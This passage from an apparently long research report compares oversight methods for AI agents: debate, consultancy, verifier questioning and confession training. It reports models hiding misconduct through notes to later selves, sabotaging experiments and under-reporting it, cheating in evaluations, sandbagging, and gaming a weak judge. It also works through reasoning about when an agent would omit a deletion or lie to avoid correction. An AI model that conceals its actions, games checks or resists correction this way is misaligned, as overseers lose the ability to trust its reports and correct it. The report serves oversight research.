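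They tested the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the experts, some of which had a calculator. Debate rewarded truth the most. Consultancy rewarded truth less than having the judge read one argument without being able to reply. It also rewarded truth less than a baseline that rewarded the expert for agreeing with whatever the judge already believed.

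Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that conversation gave the expert more opportunities to manipulate the judge. This is worrying for anyone who plans to question an agent directly, but the demonstration was small and used one weak judge. A stronger judge might use the same conversation to find a mistake.

People may also gain less from questioning a model than it appears. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who took more than one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original experiment and in a repeat.

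The extra questions may not have done any harm, since people probably kept asking when they found a problem difficult. But this result suggests a simpler explanation for the original success. Participants could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, without getting much better at spotting its mistakes. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

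### Overseers who expect a good answer

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first had to read its arguments for both possible answers.

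Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. Either the gain was small or the arguments also led people away from some correct answers. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, some with the model's advice on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

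An overseer of the database job is in a similar position. The agent is usually competent, its report is fluent and the customers' data arrived intact, so the overseer will probably ask questions they expect the agent to answer well. An argument that the job went wrong, written before the questioning starts, could counteract that expectation, but it might also make good work look doubtful.

### When the expert chooses its side

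Consultancy is rather easy to beat when half of all consultants have to defend a wrong answer, because the overseer in those cases hears only the wrong side, while a debate always includes someone defending the right answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore also studied what happens when the expert chooses which answer to defend.

Their experiments covered nine sets of questions, including maths, programming, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges were mostly weaker models. The judge asked questions only in consultancies. When the experts were assigned answers to defend, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with a judge who answered without any help, debate did clearly better when the experts had an article the judge couldn't see, but gave little or no benefit when everyone had the same information.

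In open consultancy, the expert defends its own answer to the question. As the expert, Gemini chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second model defended the other answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at recognising a right one.

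Open debate did not make judges more accurate overall. On questions with a hidden article, they were more accurate in open consultancy, because the expert was right 88% of the time and they could usually be right by agreeing with it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who believes everything a truthful model says would score better than most forms of oversight, without checking any of it.

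The same problem would affect any test of interrogation that counted only correct verdicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents did something improper. An overseer who approves every job gives 900 correct verdicts but catches none of the improper jobs. A second overseer, helped by an opposing model, catches 60 of the improper jobs but wrongly rejects 90 proper ones. The second overseer gives only 870 correct verdicts, but would be far more useful if missing a deletion does much more harm than rechecking a proper job.

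Open consultancy also tests honest mistakes more than deception. Kenton and colleagues built it from existing conversations, selecting those in which the answer they had assigned matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. So when Gemini defended a wrong answer in these conversations, it was an answer Gemini would have chosen itself. An agent that knows it deleted a backup is closer to a consultant told to defend a falsehood.

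### A critic that is free to agree

More recent experiments do not force either side to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, then decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, where the judge receives arguments only from the model that solved the problem.

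The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing a hidden passage. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic joined. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two classes, correct and incorrect solutions.

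| Model that solved and criticised | Judge | Task | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

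In the first three pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides answer each other changed the judge's verdict in at most 6% of cases and did not make it more accurate.

The judge's questions contributed even less. Elasky and colleagues let the judge ask questions in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect, and dropped them from the main experiment. They also replaced the critic with a second, independent consultant on two of the programming pairings. This did not close the gap with debate on the pairing where the critic had helped, so that gain came from having somebody check the solution and not simply from hearing more argument.

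In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also relied on the critic too much. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B, as judge, had worked through the solution itself 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. A human overseer who trusts an opposing model to find every error could easily do the same.

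Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives developers reason to test, before they rely on an opposing model, whether it spots misconduct better than the overseer does alone and whether the overseer still opens the log after reading its accusations.

### A weaker model questions a stronger one

Zhang and colleagues, whose rule for accepting a claim after enough random checks was discussed earlier, simulated questioning without an opposing expert. One model answers a hard question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part. The rule's guarantee does not apply here because the verifier chooses its questions instead of checking claims at random.

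In one set of tests, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend wrong answers. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. This rose to 9.1% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance.

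Haiku's low error rate is less impressive given how it handled correct answers. When Sonnet answered the same questions normally, Haiku accepted only 66.9% of Sonnet's correct first answers without making Sonnet change them. Haiku also accepted 14.9% of the incorrect ones, so it accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate lies. A likely reason is that Sonnet made its honest mistakes on the hardest questions, while the lies covered all 198, including some where Haiku could recognise the right answer itself.

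Haiku did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a more difficult collection. It accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25.0% of its right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance was clearly not a sign that an answer was correct. Sonnet's first answer was right on 96 of the 513 questions (19%), compared with 24 of the 158 where Haiku accepted that answer unchanged (15%).

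A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers and 36.9% of its incorrect ones. Overall, 42% of the first answers were correct, compared with 59% of the accepted ones, so about two in five accepted answers were still wrong.

Being free to ask anything isn't enough if the questioner can't judge the replies. Haiku could find the weakest part of an argument and challenge it, but on the harder questions it probably couldn't tell a good defence from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether an opposing expert would have helped.

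### What changes besides the questioner

The experiments differ in who could ask questions, which makes their results hard to combine.

| Experiment | Who questioned a lone expert | Who questioned the experts in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human judge | Human judge |
| Khan and colleagues, static | GPT-4-Turbo | Nobody |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive | Human judge | Human judge |
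| Kenton and colleagues | Judge model | Nobody |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Judge model, or nobody | Nobody |
| Elasky and colleagues | Nobody | Nobody |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verifier model | No debate |

The opponent is never the questioner in these experiments. Debaters could include a question in an argument, but no rule made the other side answer it, whereas the rules of OpenAI's 2019 debates and of courtroom cross-examination require an answer. Debate's advantage in these experiments is therefore evidence for having an opponent who can speak, but only indirect evidence for letting an opponent interrogate the agent.

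Moving from consultancy to debate also adds an opponent who knows the material and wants to expose the other side's errors. The opponent may produce the missing passage without being asked. Any improvement could come from the opponent's knowledge, its motivation, or the judge hearing both sides. These possible causes all change together, which is the main confound in comparisons of the two arrangements.

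Two results help separate the effect of what the opponent knows from the effect of who asks the questions. Michael and colleagues kept the judge as questioner and added an informed opponent, and accuracy rose by ten points. Khan and colleagues changed who questioned a lone consultant, without giving either questioner more knowledge, and found no clear effect. Together, these results suggest that the opponent's knowledge matters more. The courtroom experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues also suggests this, since opponents outdid the judge only when they had some idea of the hidden fact.

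### An experiment that would separate them

To find out whether the choice of questioner matters in itself, researchers would have to give different questioners the same knowledge. They could begin with several hundred finished agent jobs, some of which contain a hidden act such as the deletion at step 612. One model would read each log and write a short note about anything suspicious. The researchers would then question the agent in four ways:

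| What the questioner has read | Overseer asks | Opposing model asks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Ordinary consultancy | Questioning by an uninformed opponent |
| The report and the note | Consultancy with a tip-off | Questioning by an informed opponent |

The opposing model would be a fresh copy given the note but not the log, so it would have no more information than the overseer. Each questioner could ask ten questions. A separate judge would then read the report, the questions and the answers, check any steps the agent cited, and give a verdict. The judge must not see the note, because the note could then affect the verdict even if nobody asked a good question.

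If the overseer did as well as the opposing model when both had the note, the model would be useful mainly for reading logs, and the overseer could keep control of the questions. If the opposing model still did better, it would have to be better at questioning or search harder for faults. In a fifth group, a judge would read the report and the note without any questioning. Elasky and colleagues found that a single written criticism provided nearly all the benefit in their experiments, so this group might do surprisingly well.

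By the earlier calculation, the experiment would need around a thousand verdicts in each group to detect a five-point difference between two questioners. Researchers could run most of it with models as overseers and judges, then repeat the most important comparison with people. They should report missed misconduct and false accusations separately. They should also include careless agents, to see whether an arrangement that works on them also works on agents that evade deliberately.

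### From stories to an agent's own actions

Nearly all of these experiments concern a story, a puzzle or a program. The expert knows the answer or can work it out, but hasn't done anything it might want to hide. The interrogation experiments by Pramod and colleagues came closer to testing an agent with something to hide. The researchers found that stating a specific concern helped, which again suggests that the questioner's knowledge matters more than the mere chance to ask.

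Judges in the story experiments also had the advantage of starting with a specific question and two possible answers, one of which was right. They knew what the dispute was about even if the consultant hid the evidence. Nobody tells the overseer of the database job that the choice is between "the agent deleted a backup" and "the agent deleted nothing". An overseer who has to think of that question first will probably do worse than the consultancy judges did.

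The lies were also artificial, because researchers instructed the models to defend false answers. Khan and colleagues had to adjust their instructions repeatedly because models often conceded when arguing for the wrong side. An agent with its own reason to hide a deletion might be much more persistent, or it might be worse at hiding it than a model with detailed instructions on how to argue.

An overseer can verify quotations from a log, just as Khan and colleagues used software to verify the experts' quotations from stories. Judge models were less accurate in both debate and consultancy when they saw the arguments without the quotations, and most accurate when they saw the quotations alone. An overseer might therefore do best with an opposing model that points to step 612, shows the log entry and adds as little argument as possible. The overseer would still need to check that the entry is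 relevant, because a genuine entry can also support a misleading accusation.

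## When the agent chooses what to report

If what a questioner knows matters more than who the questioner is, the agent is an obvious candidate to choose the questions. It ran every command in the database job, so it should know better than anyone which of the 1,000 steps the company would object to. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its own work can draw on reasoning it never wrote down, because traces of that reasoning remain in its internal activity. They have not measured how much this helps.

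An agent that wants to hide the deletion can use the same knowledge to report only the harmless steps. Letting the agent choose what to report therefore makes sense only if it has a reason to report the worst thing it did.

### Agents with no reason to tell

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models misbehaved. *'Be transparent only if asked'* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in one set of cases, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents left notes for their later selves to hide mistakes or misconduct from the people overseeing them. OpenAI said this happened "many" times. One note told the later agent to "be transparent only if asked". An agent that followed this advice would not have to lie, but it would leave the overseer to think of the right question.

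Anthropic saw this pattern in a simulated AI laboratory, where some models sabotaged experiments they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the values an experiment needed with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when someone asked it directly to vouch for the work. Several other models also interfered without permission but reported it.

Asking directly does not always work either. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security exercises in which every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the system that ran the exercise. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably acknowledge this, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely thought it was allowed.

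A request such as "List everything you did that the company might object to" is a problem because the agent has to judge what is objectionable. "List every file you deleted" needs no such judgement, but the overseer has to think to ask about deletions.

Models also tend to play down their faults when they describe themselves in general terms. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their behaviour in situations described only in the abstract. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect) and understated harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement but raised the correlation only to 0.16. These were predictions rather than reports on finished work, but an overseer could still ask what agents typically get wrong in a database move and use the answer as a checklist.

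### How a confession works

In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to give a model a reason to report on itself. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The model does its task and gives an answer, which earns the usual reward.
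2. A fixed message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including unstated ones.
4. It says whether the answer met each one, then lists any ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
5. A separate judge model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
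6. That score rewards only the report. The answer keeps its own reward, whatever the model admits.

Barak and colleagues compare this to a tip line where culprits can collect the reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds of the crime.

The developer controls the request, but the model effectively writes the detailed questions in step 3. For the database job, it might list "move all customer data", "pass the tests" and "delete nothing that existed before without permission" as objectives. If it leaves out the last one, it can truthfully say that it met every objective, whereas including it would force the agent to admit the deletion or lie about it.

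The judge is supposed to penalise an incomplete list. It has to notice that an objective is missing, but it doesn't need to know about step 612. A rule against destroying old data is easy to think of for any database job. An agent could more easily leave out an objective specific to one company, such as keeping backups for seven years, without the judge noticing.

OpenAI's request covers only the model's most recent answer. An overseer would need to ask about the whole job, and the agent would need access to its full log, because it can't confess to actions it no longer has a record of.

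### What the evaluations found

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes twelve evaluations of the trained model, covering areas such as following instructions, resisting attempts to get around its rules, and giving accurate facts. In one, the model was told to write a program that ran in essentially no time, which is impossible. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

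OpenAI's headline figure is that the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of all answers, averaged across the evaluations. Those answers include ones where the model did nothing wrong, so a model that misbehaved in 10% of its answers and did not confess in 44% of those cases would also score 4.4%. An overseer needs to know what share of misconduct goes unreported, which must be higher than 4.4%.

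On five tests for hallucination (making up facts), the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of answers, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of answers it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, so roughly one confession in five was false. These proportions are approximate because the four published categories add up to only 95.3%. An overseer can tolerate false confessions if each takes a minute to check, but not if they lead to punishment.

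OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was nearly always confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. That is good news about ordinary errors. But the researchers designed the evaluations to provoke bad answers, not to give the model a reason to lie about them afterwards, so we can't learn much from them about an agent that is determined to hide something.

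Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A judge sorted them by whether the model tied its bad behaviour to a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, said it was unsure, left it out or denied it. Training made a model that had misbehaved more likely to name the behaviour as a failure and less likely to say only that it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well.

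The results appeared to get worse on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In this evaluation, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and found most of them borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

If a model admits to wrong answers but not to its motive, it will look weak at the subject to an overseer, even though it was actually trying to influence its developers' decision. Likewise, the database agent could confess that a file was missing from the backup store without saying that it had deleted the file to make the job look finished.

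### A judge that could not count

Models often learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so Joglekar and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. They asked the model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures as training went on.

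The same weak judge also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had failed. Barak and colleagues think this happened because the judge could easily confirm that a sentence had the wrong length once the model had pointed it out.

This is the best evidence that the method can work when the main reward teaches a model to cheat. But the researchers did not repeat the run without confession training, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from it. The judge could also easily see the miscounted sentences, whereas a deletion in a 1,000-step log is much harder to notice if the agent doesn't mention it.

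### Why honesty might be the easiest answer

Barak and colleagues do not assume that the confession judge is hard to fool. They argue that a model will be honest because honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward, and the argument depends on four premises:

- Admitting misconduct costs the model nothing, because the main answer keeps its reward.
- The model knows what it did wrong and can point to the evidence.
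- The judge can confirm a fault that the model points out more easily than it can find a hidden one.
- As a result, the judge accepts an honest confession more often than a false one.

Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. It has a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake one, so cheating is the best way to earn the main reward. It must then report whether it cheated. If the confession judge would accept a false denial 50% of the time and an honest admission 90% of the time, the model does better by admitting that it cheated. This would hold as long as the judge accepted honest admissions more than half the time.

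The first premise follows from how the training works. The second is plausible for deliberate misconduct, and OpenAI's finding that most failures came from confusion supports it. The third is usually true, for the same reason that a debate judge can check one step more easily than a whole argument.

The last premise is weakest in the cases that matter most, where the act is well hidden and the agent's chance of fooling the judge is higher than 50%. Suppose the judge would miss the deletion 98% of the time if the agent left it out, and would misunderstand or wrongly reject an honest account 5% of the time. The agent would then be rewarded 98% of the time for staying silent but only 95% of the time for being honest, so training would teach it to stay silent. It could do even better by confessing to something trivial, such as a badly named configuration file, if the judge takes this as a sign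 of honesty.

Developers could add a penalty for omissions that the judge discovers. If an agent earns 1 point for an accepted report and loses P points for a discovered omission, staying silent earns it 0.98 − 0.02P points on average. It would earn more by being honest once P is more than 1.5. But if the judge missed 99.9% of omissions, P would have to be more than 49, and an honest agent that had forgotten something could receive the same penalty. Improving the judge helps more than increasing the penalty. Developers could also plant known faults in training jobs, although a capable agent might learn to recognise those jobs.

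### When confessing has consequences

The promise that nothing in a confession counts against the model holds only during training. Once the agent is in use, the company will want to act on what the agent admits. It might restore the backup, undo the agent's work, restrict its access or have the developer retrain it. An agent that cares about any of these outcomes has a reason to keep quiet, and it gets no reward for confessing that could outweigh that reason.

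Suppose such an agent also wants to do well in training and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is still in training. If a confession would earn the reward 95% of the time and a lie 50%, lying lowers its expected reward by 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 points. An agent that is nearly sure it has left training would therefore lie to avoid even a tiny disadvantage.

A model might not calculate like this. Training could instead teach it to confess honestly out of habit whenever it is asked, whatever the consequences. Barak and colleagues want to build confession training into all of a model's ordinary training tasks, so that it does not learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. They can do this because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. It is still unknown whether the habit would survive in an agent with something at stake.

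Even an agent with a strong habit of honest confession can mislead an overseer, because it can influence what information it will have when the request arrives. The notes from GPT-5.6 Sol's training show that agents already write to their later selves about what to disclose. The instruction "Be transparent only if asked" would do little harm to a confession, since the overseer asks for one. A note falsely stating that the company had approved the deletion would do much more harm, because a later copy of the agent might repeat it believing it was true. An overseer should therefore check an agent's notes against the original log.

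The overseer can also encourage honesty by treating an admitted fault more leniently than one discovered later. This leniency has limits, because a sensible company would not leave an agent in charge of its backups after the agent admitted deleting several of them.

### Whether the training makes models more honest

Confessions can improve without the model becoming more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and much of the later improvement came from replacing doubt with clear admissions. A model that had learned to check its work more thoroughly would produce the same result. More thorough checking would still help an overseer of careless agents, but it would do little about agents that conceal things on purpose.

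To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to start with models that lie when asked. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained such models on honest self-reports unrelated to what the models were hiding, and the average rate of honest answers across five tests rose from 27% to 52%. Some of the models had learned to lie in earlier training, so this is stronger evidence of a change in honesty, though nearly half the answers were still dishonest.

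Wang and colleagues also tried to get the model to always tell the truth in a specially marked part of its reply. None of their versions did better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the marked part. OpenAI's method also relies on separating the confession from the answer, and the experiment with the weak judge suggests that this can work. The two results are hard to reconcile without a test in which the same model has a reason to lie in its confession.

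*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates working from reporting more completely than confession training does. It puts an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches off while the model works and on for the report. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the agent does its job, whereas confession training changes the weights the agent uses for its job and could in theory make it worse at that job.

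*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes teaching agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they behave deceptively, so the report comes earlier. An overseer could then learn of the deletion in time to recover the file.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might give honest answers to the questions in a confession "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". A confession has a fixed structure built around instructions and whether the model followed them, so it might omit something important that broke no instruction.

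The section for uncertainties and judgement calls gives the agent some room to volunteer such things. If the company had never mentioned old backups, an honest agent might write, "I deleted a backup to make space, and I wasn't sure whether you needed it." But the agent has to recognise that the deletion deserves a mention. The models that AISI questioned often regarded their own cheating as acceptable, so an overseer shouldn't count on an agent to recognise this.

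A chain of thought can reveal problems that nobody asked about, because the model writes it to do the task rather than to answer questions. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's confession, its chain of thought, or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. In some, adding the confession to the chain of thought helped. They note that several tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which a report about misconduct is poorly suited to show.

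Confessions may become more useful as chains of thought become less informative. In OpenAI's tests, confessions worked even when the model had written no chain of thought. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a confession that omits the deletion is still incomplete, even if it is the only account available.

### Agents that write their own checking questions

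An agent can also choose questions to ask itself before it reports. In 2023 Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. In the more successful versions, the model answered the questions without seeing the draft, so it was less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes.

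The method works because models often answer a narrow question better than a broad one. When the researchers asked a Llama model for lists, such as politicians born in a particular city, only about 17% of the names were right. When they asked about each person separately, it was right about 70% of the time. When the model checked its own lists this way, the share of correct names rose to 36%.

Simply asking a model to review its work was much less successful at the time. Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89% after two. Newer models are better at this. In Lee's 2026 experiments, even a small model became more accurate by reconsidering its answers when it had room for a full reply. Narrow checking questions also give a model something specific to look up, unlike a general request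 to try again.

This is an easy way to improve a careless agent's report. Before writing its report on the database job, the agent could ask itself "Which files were in the backup store when I started?" and "Which of them are there now?", then answer both from the records. It might discover that one of its own scripts had deleted some files. An agent that already knows about the deletion and wants to hide it will write questions about the new server instead. The answers would make its report more accurate but no more complete, and an overseer might wrongly take the checking as a sign of candour.

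### Details that a suspect chooses to give

The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed a way to learn something from what a person chooses to report, even if the person is lying. In their verifiability approach, an interviewer lets a suspect tell their story and counts the details that somebody could check. Liars want to give enough detail to seem convincing without exposing the lie, so they may offer details that nobody can check, such as what they were thinking on the way home.

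Vrij and colleagues report that truthful people and liars differ more when interviewers ask for checkable details. This is probably because liars have few to add.

The economists Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof have analysed the approach as a game. The speaker wants the investigator to clear them, while the investigator wants the truth and can pay for an imperfect check of the speaker's statement. In this game, if the investigator merely counted details and believed every precise statement without checking it, liars would become precise too, and the investigator would learn nothing from the count.

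A simple example shows how much checking is enough. Suppose a liar gains 1 if the investigator believes a precise lie, loses 4 if a check exposes it, and gets nothing for staying vague. A check exposes an invented detail 90% of the time. If the investigator checks a share p of precise statements, a precise lie earns on average

(1 − 0.9p) × 1 − 0.9p × 4 = 1 − 4.5p.

This is positive until p reaches about 22%. If the investigator checks more often than that, the liar does better by staying vague, and vagueness becomes a useful warning sign. An overseer of an AI agent can easily check that often, because opening a record takes far less effort than finding a witness. If the agent claims that it had permission to delete the backup, the overseer should ask for the step where it received that permission, and doubt the claim if the agent replies only that the deletion was "in line with normal practice".

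The approach transfers less well to an agent that leaves something out. A suspect who was committing a crime at nine o'clock has to invent another activity for that time, and the invention is hard to support. The database agent can cite true steps and leave out step 612 without inventing anything.

To use the same idea against omissions, the overseer has to ask for a complete account. They could take the provider's list of the files that were in the backup store before the job and require the agent to say where each one is now. The agent could still choose its explanation and evidence for each file, but it could not skip the deleted backup without leaving its entry blank.
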